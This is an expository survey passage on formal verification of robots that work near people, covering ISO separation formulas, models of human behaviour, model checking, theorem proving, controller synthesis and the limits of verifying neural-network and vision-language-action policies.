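The standard does not cover every robot that works near people. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 about complete robot installations, excludes medical uses and "healthcare of a person". Hartmann and colleagues note that the part about the robots themselves also excludes consumer products for the home. The designers of a home-care robot can borrow the formula, but they need to justify their numbers some other way.

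### What the worst case costs

The reaction time, braking and allowance in the example come from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026). They simulated an arm moving objects along a fixed route for 15,000 seconds, just over four hours, near a person whose movements had been recorded. One controller calculated the arm's permitted speed from the standard formula. Another used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the arm and person would come, and could move the arm slightly off its path as well as slow it down.

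| | Standard formula | Prediction from acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 789 |
| Average speed, as a share of the planned speed | 15% | 81% |
| Points on the route that the robot reached | 100% | 93% |

The standard controller took about six minutes per lap and the other took 19 seconds. Parma and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard controller's frequent complete stops. But when they tried the faster controller on a real arm, the arm was sometimes still moving towards the person after the predicted separation had fallen below the 25-centimetre minimum, because it couldn't reverse quickly enough. The researchers call this potentially hazardous and suggest a larger minimum. Some of the extra speed may therefore have come from weakening the guarantee.

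The loss can be much smaller where people come close to the robot less often. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), stop zones that grew and shrank with the robot's speed lengthened production time by 11% compared with no safety stops.

In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) reduced the time lost in two working factory cells without changing the assumed walking speed. In each cell, a laser scanner stopped the robot when anyone entered a zone around it. A larger zone lets the robot move faster, but it also stops the robot for more people who are only passing. Which size wastes less time depends on how many people pass by, and nobody knows that number when the cell is installed.

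A camera recorded where people went over several shifts. Software replayed their paths against each possible safety zone, counted the stops and recommended the size that would lose the least time. In one cell it recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. A safety engineer reviewed each recommendation, and every zone still had to satisfy the formula, assuming a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the recorded paths did not reflect people's usual movements, the factory would lose output, but the workers would still be protected.

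### A person who keeps to stated assumptions

Assuming the worst case about the person is useful for preventing collisions, but it can't show that the robot will get anything done, because a person who may do anything could block it forever. To prove that a task succeeds, engineers usually have to assume some cooperation from the person.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that a component does its job provided that its inputs meet a stated condition. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues give the example of a planetary rover in *Verification for space robotics*. The program that chooses a route is guaranteed to pick the shortest plan, assuming that every plan it receives includes the destination. The planner that supplies the plans must guarantee that they do. When the input comes from a person, no earlier component can guarantee that it meets the condition, so the engineers need evidence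 from training, instructions or observation.

*Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014) shows how such assumptions enter a proof. It studies Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm and a tray, in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house with more than 50 sensors on its doors, drawers, seats and appliances. The robot chose its actions by following 31 rules, such as lowering the tray if it is raised and empty. Webster and colleagues translated the rules into Brahms, a language for modelling teams of people and machines, then used a translation tool to convert the result into a form that the model checker Spin could search.

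The model covered one afternoon, from noon to six. The person could sit down and watch television, go to the kitchen or living room, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. Spin explored every combination of these choices and confirmed four properties:

- If the robot believes that the person has sent it to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the robot believes that the person has sent it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
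- If someone is on the sofa and the television is drawing more than 10 watts, the robot eventually goes to the sofa and asks whether the person would like to watch together.
- If it is 5 pm, the robot eventually believes that the person's medicine is due.

Each check covered about 650,000 to 750,000 states and took 20 to 31 seconds on a laptop. The last property is weaker than the original requirement that the robot remind the person to take the medicine on time. A robot that came to believe at 5:50 that the medicine was due, but never told the person, would satisfy the formula.

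The afternoon in this model was the researchers' invention. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2016), the team replaced it with three successively refined models of the person's activities:

1. The first followed a log of what people did in real experiments. This made it more realistic, but it contained only one fixed sequence of activities, so a proof about it covered only that sequence.
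2. The second kept the activities from the log but let the person choose freely among them. The proof then covered every day that someone could put together from those activities.
3. The third allowed activities to overlap, because the researchers had noticed that people often do more than one thing at once. Someone may eat while watching television, for example.

All four properties held in all three models. The second and third each assumed less about the person than the one before, so the same result became stronger evidence. None of the models included activities missing from the log, so the proofs would not cover a person who did one of them.

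### A person described by probabilities

Ruling an action in or out is crude when people rarely do it. Engineers can instead use recordings to estimate where a person will probably be, then calculate how often the robot will be wrong.

Thumm and colleagues did this with Human3.6M, a collection of recorded human movements. Their program watches a person for two seconds, then predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It places each joint inside a ball and sets the ball's size using a method called conformal prediction. For this method, the researchers ran the program on recordings not used to train it, divided each error by the estimated uncertainty, and found the ratio that 99.99% of the results did not exceed. The radius of a new ball is this ratio multiplied by the uncertainty of the new prediction.

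The typical ball had a volume of 0.09 cubic metres, compared with 0.69 for a ball that allows for the joint moving at 2 metres per second in any direction. SARA shield can use the smaller balls in the same way as the larger ones, so the robot has to stop less often.

A joint that leaves its ball is dangerous only if the robot then hits the person in a movement that had passed the check. To estimate how often this would happen, Thumm and colleagues placed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, and four led to a dangerous contact. The robot makes 900,000 checks an hour. They multiplied this rate by upper estimates of the probability that a prediction fails and the probability that a failed prediction leads to dangerous contact. The result is at most 9.5 dangerous failures in ten million hours, with 99.999% confidence, which is below the limit of 10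 for performance level d, the safety grade that such robots commonly need. The researchers add that the grade also requires safeguards against faulty hardware and software, which their system lacks. With the larger balls, the upper estimate was 1.6 failures, so using the smaller balls saves space but makes the system somewhat less safe.

These figures depend on the test conditions. In the simulation, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour. The researchers removed any test recording in which part of the body moved faster than 2 metres per second, so the probabilistic model still relies on the conventional speed limit.

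The method's guarantee requires new movements to come from the same source as those used to set the size of the balls. The researchers set the size with one person's recordings and tested it on another's. Joints left their balls 1.6 times in 10,000, compared with a target of once in 10,000. The excess is small and may or may not be due to the second person's way of moving. A test on one person can't show how much the rate varies between people.

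### A person with beliefs and intentions

None of these descriptions includes the person's reasons for acting, so none can express a joint goal, which depends on what each party wants and believes. The Brahms language can express joint goals. NASA's Ames Research Center, which took over its development in 1998, uses it to model how people work as well as what software does.

A person in a Brahms model has beliefs and two kinds of rule. A *workframe* starts an activity, which takes time, when the person holds certain beliefs. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, someone who believes they are hungry enough, and has chosen a diner but is not there yet, goes to it. A *thoughtframe* derives new beliefs from old ones and takes no time. Brahms stores beliefs separately from facts, so a person in the model can be mistaken. New information can interrupt an activity, as when data arrives while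 a scientist is waiting for it.

Cardoso and colleagues describe a Brahms model of an astronaut and a rover at an outpost on the Moon or Mars. The astronaut puts on a spacesuit, leaves through an airlock, works outside and returns at the end of the day. Outside, the astronaut may build, survey, make a filmed excursion or do something that needs no help. Spin explored every choice and found no violation of four requirements:

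- When the astronaut is doing something that needs no help, the rover surveys by itself.
- When the astronaut wants to build, the rover adopts the goal of helping.
- When the astronaut decides to leave the habitat, the rover turns on its camera so that others can watch.
- When the astronaut is inside, the rover monitors the habitat.

The requirement about building is close to a shared goal, because it concerns what both parties want. But it is weaker than the joint persistent goal that Levesque and colleagues defined, because the rover doesn't have to tell the astronaut if it finds that it can't help. None of the four requirements has a deadline, so the rover could wait to turn on its camera until the astronaut was through the airlock and the hazardous part was over.

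The main weakness of this approach is that it provides no evidence that real astronauts think the way the model assumes. A workframe is a programmer's theory of how a belief leads to an action, and Spin checks only what follows from that theory. Fisher and colleagues expected that accurate descriptions of teamwork would be hard to write, and that models beyond some level of complexity would be too hard to check.

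### People differ, and they change

All robots of one type can share a model, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that there is no model of a "typical" person. People differ in age, background and ability. The same person may also be more tired in the evening than in the morning, and a patient's abilities may improve or decline over months. People also grow less cautious with machines they know, cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles.

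The worst-case description works best here. The guarantee still covers a worker who has stopped being careful and walks close to the arm, although the robot stops more often. But the guarantee depends on the person staying within the assumed speed limit. In the example above, someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.65 metres in the time the robot needs to stop. That is more than the separation distance, so the runner would reach the arm while it was still moving.

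A guarantee that assumes certain behaviour from a person can fail when that behaviour changes, even if the robot stays the same. In their first week, a worker may always say "ready" before pulling on a part, but after a thousand handovers they may pull without saying it. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the worker is no longer true. Similarly, the worker in the model of BERT 2 always looks and pulls correctly, but a real worker may do so only while the robot is new.

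Probabilities can also go out of date without anyone noticing, and the margin may be small. The limit that Thumm and colleagues calculated is 5% below the ceiling. If the danger rises in proportion to the time that the person spends in the robot's path, about seven more seconds an hour would use up that margin. A worker who had become comfortable with the robot could easily spend that much longer near it.

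Of the four, only a model with beliefs can represent the cause of such a change. An engineer could add a rule that someone who has seen the robot stop a hundred times believes it always will, and so walks in front of it. The robot's reliability would then make the person bolder. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call for research on this kind of feedback, and suggest that it may explain why driving habits differ between countries. But the engineer would need to know whether the change takes ten stops or a hundred, and a model checker can't determine that.

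### Keeping the model up to date

One response is to look for signs that the person no longer fits the model. Some signs are much the same for everyone. Kress-Gazit and colleagues cite cars that track the driver's eyes and suggest a break if the driver stares or stops looking around. A runtime monitor can also check a stated assumption directly, for example by recording every pull that comes without a "ready". It detects the first such pull only after it happens, so the robot needs a safe response even to that first pull.

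Thumm and colleagues included a monitor that flags images and movements unlike those in the training data. It distinguished pictures of people from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, but it flagged only two of the 436 predictions in which a joint left its ball. Such a monitor may detect a failed camera or something strange in view, but it gives little warning when a familiar person starts to reach differently.

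Another response is to fit the model to the individual. This matters most in care, where one person may need help to lift an arm and another only a reminder. But a personal model needs data from that person, and with the method that Thumm and colleagues used, a 99.99% target requires at least 9,999 recorded examples. Each example lasts 2.4 seconds, so recording them without overlap would take more than six hours of movement from each person, who might be tired by the end. The robot would also have to recognise each person and use a broader model for visitors.

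Engineers can sometimes limit a change in a person, such as tiredness, instead of modelling it. Cardoso and colleagues give a sample formula that requires an astronaut to rest for three units of time after finishing a survey. With this rule, the engineers don't have to predict how a tired astronaut behaves, but someone has to make sure that the astronaut rests.

Updating a model also means repeating the work that relied on it. The companies in the trial by Bajrami and colleagues were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change required a new risk assessment. The researchers could not recruit any other companies. They cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 66% of respondents expected safety data to help with risk assessment but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use it to reassess a robot already in operation, whose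 users have had time to change.

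## What does a proof about a robot establish, and what does it leave out?

Each proof described so far shows that every behaviour of a model meets the specification as long as the assumptions hold. The real robot also meets the specification if the model is faithful, meaning that everything the robot and the people around it can do matches some behaviour of the model.

Let *M* be the set of runs that the model allows, *A* the runs in which the assumptions hold, *S* the runs that meet the specification, and *R* the runs that can occur in the real world.

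- The proof shows that every run in both *M* and *A* is in *S*.
- If the model is faithful, every run in *R* is in *M*.
- It follows that every run in both *R* and *A* is in *S*.

A faithful model must include every run that can occur. It may also include runs that never occur, but the proof may then fail even though the robot is safe.

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) also distinguish an abstract guarantee about a model from an operational guarantee about a real machine in its surroundings. They count the model's accuracy as one more assumption. It is useful to keep this assumption separate from the others, because engineers check a model by measuring the machine, and check most other assumptions by watching people and places.

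### Model checking

A model checker takes in a model with a finite number of states and a requirement in temporal logic. It works in four steps:

1. It negates the requirement, so that the formula describes violations, and translates the result into a Büchi automaton.
2. It pairs every state of the model with every state of the automaton. A path through these pairs is a behaviour of the model together with the automaton's reading of it.
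3. It searches the pairs for a lasso, as in the test for satisfiability.
4. If it finds one, it returns the path as a counterexample. If it has searched every pair it can reach and found none, the requirement holds in the model.

Suppose a model of a handover has three states: the worker is not ready, the worker is ready but the robot is still holding the part, and the robot has let go. The sensors sometimes misread a ready worker, so the model can remain in the middle state. If an engineer checks whether a ready worker eventually gets the part, the model checker returns a run in which the sensors misread the worker forever. If the engineer then adds the assumption that the sensors are eventually right, the requirement holds.

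The main limit is the number of states, which multiplies with every part of the system. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares with eight headings, one robot has 80,000 states, two have 6.4 billion and three have 512 trillion. Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) made such a problem manageable in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* by dividing the map, the robots' movements and the laser readings into coarse steps, and looking up results they had calculated in advance.

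### Theorem proving

In theorem proving, a person or a program writes a proof that a requirement follows from axioms describing the system. A proof checker then tests each step against the rules of logic and accepts or rejects the proof.

To prove a safety property, engineers often look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Take an arm moving at speed *v* towards a wall at distance *d*. It can brake at a rate *b*, so it needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. The invariant is that enough room remains:

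*d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*

- The arm starts at rest, so the right-hand side is zero and the invariant holds.
- The controller lets the arm keep its speed or accelerate only if the invariant will still hold at the end of the step. Otherwise the arm brakes.
- While the arm brakes, *d* and *v*²/2*b* both shrink at the rate *v*, so the difference between them stays the same.

The invariant therefore always holds. Since *v*²/2*b* is never negative, *d* is never negative either, so the arm never goes through the wall. The proof covers every speed and distance, whereas a model checker would usually have to divide both into steps.

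This method is limited mostly by the effort it takes. When an attempt fails, the requirement may be false, or it may be true but nobody has found the proof, and the method doesn't supply a counterexample to show which. Proofs can also be very long. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, whose formal proof in a system called Rocq takes about 60,000 lines.

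### Correct-by-construction synthesis

Synthesis takes in a specification and a description of what the robot can do, and returns a control strategy or reports that it found none. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* illustrates it with a robot in an office. The robot has to keep visiting the kitchen, go to the meeting room after each visit, recharge regularly, stay within range of the wifi and avoid an epoxy floor. The software proceeds as follows:

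1. It divides the floor into regions within which the same propositions are true. The edge of the wifi range, for example, cuts both the lab and the office in two.
2. It lists the moves the robot can make between regions.
3. It translates the specification into a Büchi automaton and pairs the automaton's states with the regions.
4. It searches for a lasso. This time the lasso is a success, because the automaton describes behaviour that people want.
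5. It reads off the robot's moves along the lasso.

If people can interfere with the robot, the search becomes the game against the surroundings described earlier, which takes much more computation. Requirements with measured quantities also add computation. One method turns them into an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each moment at which a condition might become true. A requirement that something happen within two seconds needs 21 such variables if the software uses steps of a tenth of a second, and the number grows with longer movements, finer time steps and more complicated formulas.

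When no strategy meets the specification, engineers can repair the specification or give the robot a new skill. They can also look for the strategy that violates the specification least, but then they have no guarantee that the robot will meet it.

### A robot that answers a fall too late

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate a counterexample with a candidate design for ALMI, the home-care robot, in which the engineers accidentally prioritized finishing the current task over responding to emergencies. The engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots. Software translates the diagram into a process algebra and checks it against the rule that the robot must call for help within four minutes of a fall if the person assents.

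The checker returns a sequence of events in which the robot announces a meal and starts fetching ingredients, and the person falls. Each "tock" in the sequence marks one minute.

| Event | Tocks since the fall |
|---|---|
| The person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients | 0 |
| The robot abandons the fetching | 3 |
| Last moment at which a call would obey the rule | 4 |
| The robot establishes that the person assents, and calls | 5 |

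The fifth tock breaks the rule. In this run the robot gives up fetching the ingredients after three minutes, then takes two more minutes to call. It would have met the deadline if it had given up at once and still taken two minutes to call, or if it had given up after three minutes and called within a minute.

The sequence also shows a problem that the rule doesn't cover, which is that the robot doesn't find out whether the person assents until the fifth minute. By then, someone who could have answered at first may have lost consciousness. An engineer who only shortened the delay to four minutes would satisfy the checker without fixing this problem.

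### Searching for an environment that defeats a drone

The ALMI check fixes the rules and the design and searches through sequences of events. A solver can also search through the places where a robot might have to work. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, does this for a single drone that has to fly a mission and land. The model includes the drone's step-by-step movement in three dimensions, its battery, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits. The mission fails if the drone enters an emergency state from which it can't safely recover.

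The verification uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a mixture of logical and arithmetical conditions. The solver searches for an environment within set bounds, and a flight through it, in which the drone breaks a mission requirement. If it finds one, it returns the layout and the flight path. If it proves that none exists, then according to the model, the drone's policy is correct for every environment within the bounds.

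Sampled tests can miss rare failures. In an airspace of 20 by 20 by 10 cells, there are about 10.7 billion ways to place three obstacles that each fill one cell. If 1,000 of these placements make the mission fail, a million random tests have only about a 9% chance of including even one of them. A solver that completes its search is certain to find one.

But the solver's result does not show how common such placements are. If 30 out of 1,000 tests fail, and the tests resemble the places where the drone will fly, its operators can expect it to fail on roughly 3% of missions. The solver would return a single bad placement whether the failure rate was 3% or one in a billion. Tests can also use the real drone instead of the simplified model that the solver needs.

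The solver's answer also depends on the bounds. It doesn't cover an environment with even one more obstacle than the query allows. If the bounds are too wide, they may include layouts that no drone could survive, such as a landing site sealed off by obstacles, and the solver will return one. Engineers then have to exclude such layouts, and each exclusion is an assumption about where people will use the drone.

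### When the requirement is not what people wanted

A proof can be valid, and the robot can match it exactly, even when the requirement is wrong. For example, ALMI's original rule about falls prohibited the robot from calling for help for an unconscious person.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* says that its office robot must avoid the epoxy floor, but the last part of the printed formula is ¬G *epoxy*, which means "the robot is not always on the epoxy floor". A robot that drove across the wet floor every hour would satisfy this as long as it was somewhere else at least once. The intended requirement is G ¬*epoxy*, "the robot is always off the epoxy floor". A plan synthesized from the printed formula would be correct by construction, but following it might still ruin the floor.

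More proof helps only if someone knows what to check for. An engineer who suspected the mistake could use a tool to check whether any run that satisfies the formula has the robot on the epoxy, and the tool would immediately produce one. To find errors that nobody suspects, the people who will live or work with the robot need to see examples of what the specification allows.

### When the model differs from the machine

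Trinh and colleagues checked the accuracy of their model unusually carefully. They wrote a formal model of several mobile robots and matching code for ROS2, a widely used software system for robots. Running the code in simulation revealed problems they had not seen in the model, such as robots taking roundabout routes or turning away from obstacles too early. They corrected the code, updated the model to match, and adjusted the model's level of detail until it behaved like the code in selected scenarios. Further simulations confirmed the model checker's predictions, including some rare safety problems.

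This is good evidence that the model matches the simulation, but neither is a physical robot. For example, a robot in the model stops if the free space ahead is less than a constant. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the right distance depends on inertia, speed and braking distance, and say they fixed it for simplicity. For a robot that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 20 centimetres at 1 metre per second and 80 centimetres at 2. With a constant of 50 centimetres, the robot would stop in time at the lower speed but collide at the higher one.

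Real hardware has produced this kind of surprise, as when the arm that Parma and colleagues tested could not reverse quickly enough.

Proof can close part of this gap. Engineers can write a more detailed model, with braking that depends on speed, and prove that every behaviour of the detailed model also occurs in the simple one. Any requirement proved for the simple model then holds for the detailed one. They can repeat this with more detail, but eventually someone has to measure a real machine. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes formal reasoning, which establishes properties within a model, from experiments, which show how well the model corresponds to the world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) warns that checks which only analyse or run a robot's program overstate how correctly the robot will behave physically.

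### When an assumption fails in use

Even with a good model, a guarantee depends on conditions, and sensors often fail to meet them. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin describe a safety guarantee that holds only if at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing. Suppose a robot's camera takes ten readings a second, and its guarantee allows for two missing readings out of any ten in a row. If a loose sleeve covers the lens for half a second, the robot misses five readings and the guarantee no longer applies, even if the model describes the robot perfectly.

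A proof about a robot may also depend on assumptions that the paper doesn't state. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and labelled each by its subject. About 54% of the labels concerned the model and only 8.5% sensing or perception. They conclude that many papers take accurate sensing for granted without saying so. They left out research on interaction with people, so their figures don't show how often assumptions about people go unstated.

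*Safe-ROS* (2025) adds a separate safety layer that detects hazards and brings an autonomous inspection robot to a safe state. The paper specifies the layer's requirements in FRET and uses a model checker to verify the layer's decisions. But the methods for interpreting sensor data are approximate, and the verification assumes that behaviour involves no chance. The proof therefore shows only that the layer responds correctly to a hazard once the layer has detected it.

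Proving one assumption can require another. Engineers might prove that the camera's software never drops more than two readings out of ten, but that proof would assume that nothing covers the lens, and no proof can guarantee that a person's sleeve won't. A runtime monitor can count missing readings and stop the robot when there are too many, so that the failure doesn't go unnoticed. That works only if stopping is safe, which it may not be if the robot is supporting someone's weight.

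### When the code or the tool is faulty

A robot runs compiled code, which may differ from the robot's model because a programmer made a mistake or a compiler translated the program wrongly. According to Trinh and colleagues, how to ensure that code correctly represents a model is an open question. For ALMI, existing tools can generate code from a verified RoboChart diagram, which avoids the programmer's mistakes but relies on the generator being correct.

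Engineers can shorten this chain in several ways. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, check a robot's decision-making program directly by exploring its possible executions, so they don't need a separate model of it. CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* counts among the early successes of software verification, is a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. Engineers can also prove properties of the compiled program directly, so that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes such a proof for a complete Linux program on the type of processor found in most personal computers.

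The verification tool may be wrong too. An engineer can expose a model checker's false counterexample by replaying it, but has nothing to replay if the tool wrongly reports no violations. Theorem provers have an advantage because a separate proof checker examines the finished proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that this checker is a small, verified program, so it hardly matters how unreliable the proof's writer is. Even if a language model writes the proof and invents nonsense, the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

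Further proof can help close this gap more than any other, because programs, compilers and proof checkers are already formal objects. Engineers can reason about them without first simplifying a physical thing. The processor is physical, so it still needs its own model.

### Proofs about software have become much cheaper

Until recently, few organisations could afford to close this gap. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, May 2026) still described verified code as so expensive to write that companies rarely used it in their products.

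Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, about 3,000 times the length of the four-colour proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They are too long for anyone to read in full, but a proof checker can test every line.

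The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of the test programs, the proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. As with the drone, the proofs cover every case within set bounds instead of a sample. They also rely on a model of the RISC-V processor and of Linux, so a program could still fail if a real chip differs from that model.

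A manufacturer could use such proofs to rule out crashes in the software that controls a robot's arm or reads its camera. This would be valuable because a robot whose program crashes while holding someone's arm may hurt them. But the faulty ALMI design would pass, because its program could run on every input without crashing and still call for help after five minutes.

"The program does not crash" is also an unusually easy requirement to agree on, since it suits almost every program and needs no description of the people who use it. "The robot helps someone dress at a comfortable pace" applies to far fewer programs and requires a description of the person being helped. Kleppmann, who predicted in 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into general use, expected the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. AI can also help draft specifications. However, *When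 the World Is the Test Suite* cites a 2025 case study in which GPT-5, a language model since superseded, usually wrote formal models with valid syntax, but it remained unclear whether the models had the right meaning, which a proof checker can't test.

### Is provable safety realistic for physical systems?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI systems should aim for guarantees of this kind, including for systems that act in the physical world. Their proposal has three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They want the world model to represent its own uncertainty, so a guarantee may be a limit on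 the probability of harm.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs give strong guarantees only about systems of symbols. Dickson argues that the most serious hazards are too complex to model, that nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough, and that a guarantee about a physical machine would stay valid only with constant inspection. If Dickson is right, making proofs easier to produce will not help much, because producing them is not the main obstacle.

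Fisher, Dennis and Webster had already accepted in 2013 that no model of the real world can be precise, so they prove only that a robot never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. The proof doesn't cover what happens when the robot acts. They compare this with how we judge people, who count as behaving safely if they take account of the information they have and competently choose the safest option. For ALMI, such a proof would show that the robot will decide to call for help if it believes someone has fallen. A robot with a broken camera would pass, because it would never believe that anyone had fallen. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore leave the robot's movements and hardware to mathematical analysis and testing.

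Dickson's point about precision is weaker than it looks, because a model can be imprecise and still faithful as long as it includes everything that can happen. SARA shield, the program that stops an arm before it can touch someone, needs correct sensing and an upper limit on how fast people can move, but it doesn't need a model of what they want. Engineers can measure how long the arm takes to stop and add a margin. *When the World Is the Test Suite* finds that small, stable requirements, such as speed limits and workspace boundaries, are easier to specify.

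The assumptions behind a proof can stop being true as a robot is used. Brakes wear out, cameras shift and people give the robot heavier loads, so a stopping time measured when it was new may later be an underestimate. Factories already inspect dangerous machines regularly and could check a proof's assumptions at the same time, but few households would do this for a care robot.

Complexity is the most serious difficulty, because a model that includes everything may include too much and make the robot keep stopping, as the standard controller did in the simulation by Parma and colleagues. Engineers can avoid some of these stops with a more detailed model, but then they have more to measure and more that could be wrong. They could also divide the robot into parts and prove properties of each part separately, under assumptions about the others. For robots with learned behaviour, *Formal Methods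 in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that nobody has yet done this at the scale needed for practical use.

Provable safety is a realistic aim where a crude model is enough, such as for keeping a robot's moving arm away from people. It is much less realistic for a requirement such as "never injure the user". A dressing robot has to press on a person's arm, so its engineers would need to know how much force that person's shoulder can bear today, and a proof would have to assume that figure.

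## What can be verified when the robot's behaviour is learned?

BERT 2 and Care-O-bot follow rules that people wrote, so engineers can translate those rules into a model and check it. In many newer robots, a neural network chooses the movements instead, and its choices depend on millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers set during training.

The most general of these networks are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "pass me the table leg" into movement:

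1. The software converts patches of the image and pieces of the instruction into lists of numbers.
2. A large network combines these lists. Its developers have usually trained it first on pictures and text, then on recordings of robots at work.
3. The network outputs a movement. For an arm this is often seven numbers: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how it turns and one for opening or closing it.
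4. The robot carries out the movement, takes a new image and repeats the process.

Models differ in the third step. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes some that produce movements as a series of symbols, much as a language model produces words, and others that refine random numbers into a movement.

BERT 2's program tests three conditions before it opens the gripper, and an engineer can prove properties of that test, but a vision-language-action model may contain no number that represents whether the worker is ready.

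Perception is harder still to specify. To prove that a robot detects every person in view, an engineer would need a formula that determines whether any given image shows a person, and nobody has written one. People may be crouching, half hidden behind a door or lying under a blanket, and a coat on a hook can look like a person. Engineers therefore train networks on labelled examples instead.

Checking every possible image one by one is also impossible. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, far smaller than a robot's camera produces, can take more than 10^19,000 forms. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) likewise argues that, for text, a proof about all inputs is practical only if a rule or formula describes which inputs it covers.

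### Proofs about the network itself

Engineers can prove that a neural network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. The region is usually one real image plus small changes to it, such as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. The network must give all these images the same label. A person has to label the original image, so the proof extends one human judgement only to very similar images.

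*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses a small example to show how such limits are calculated. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the output is *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. Suppose *z* sets the speed of an arm and must never exceed 3.

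- The quickest method calculates a range for each number separately. Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so *z* lies between −4 and 4. This is true but too loose to settle the question.
- A better method keeps track of how each number depends on the inputs. Here *x*₂ cancels out, so *z* = 2*x*₁, which is never more than 2. This proves the requirement.
- The software can also split the region and repeat the quick method on each part. If *x*₂ is between 0 and 1, *y*₁ is at most 2 and *y*₂ at most 1, so *z* is at most 3. The other half gives the same limit, which again proves the requirement.

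Real networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which makes the calculation harder. The best tools combine the second and third methods. Splitting eventually gives a definite answer, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. Memory also limits the calculation, which normally has to fit on one graphics processor.

An annual competition shows how far this has come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. These are its results on five of the benchmarks:

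| Network's task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Classify small images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Recognise indoor objects when the camera shifts | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Classify photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

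The largest network in the table, with 138 million parameters, was already a benchmark in the 2025 competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. But transformers, which most vision-language-action models use, are much harder to check. The competition's vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems unsettled. OpenVLA, a well-known vision-language-action model, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as the largest network in the table and 90,000 times as many as the competition's transformers.

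Researchers therefore check language models in pieces. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of the attention calculations in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

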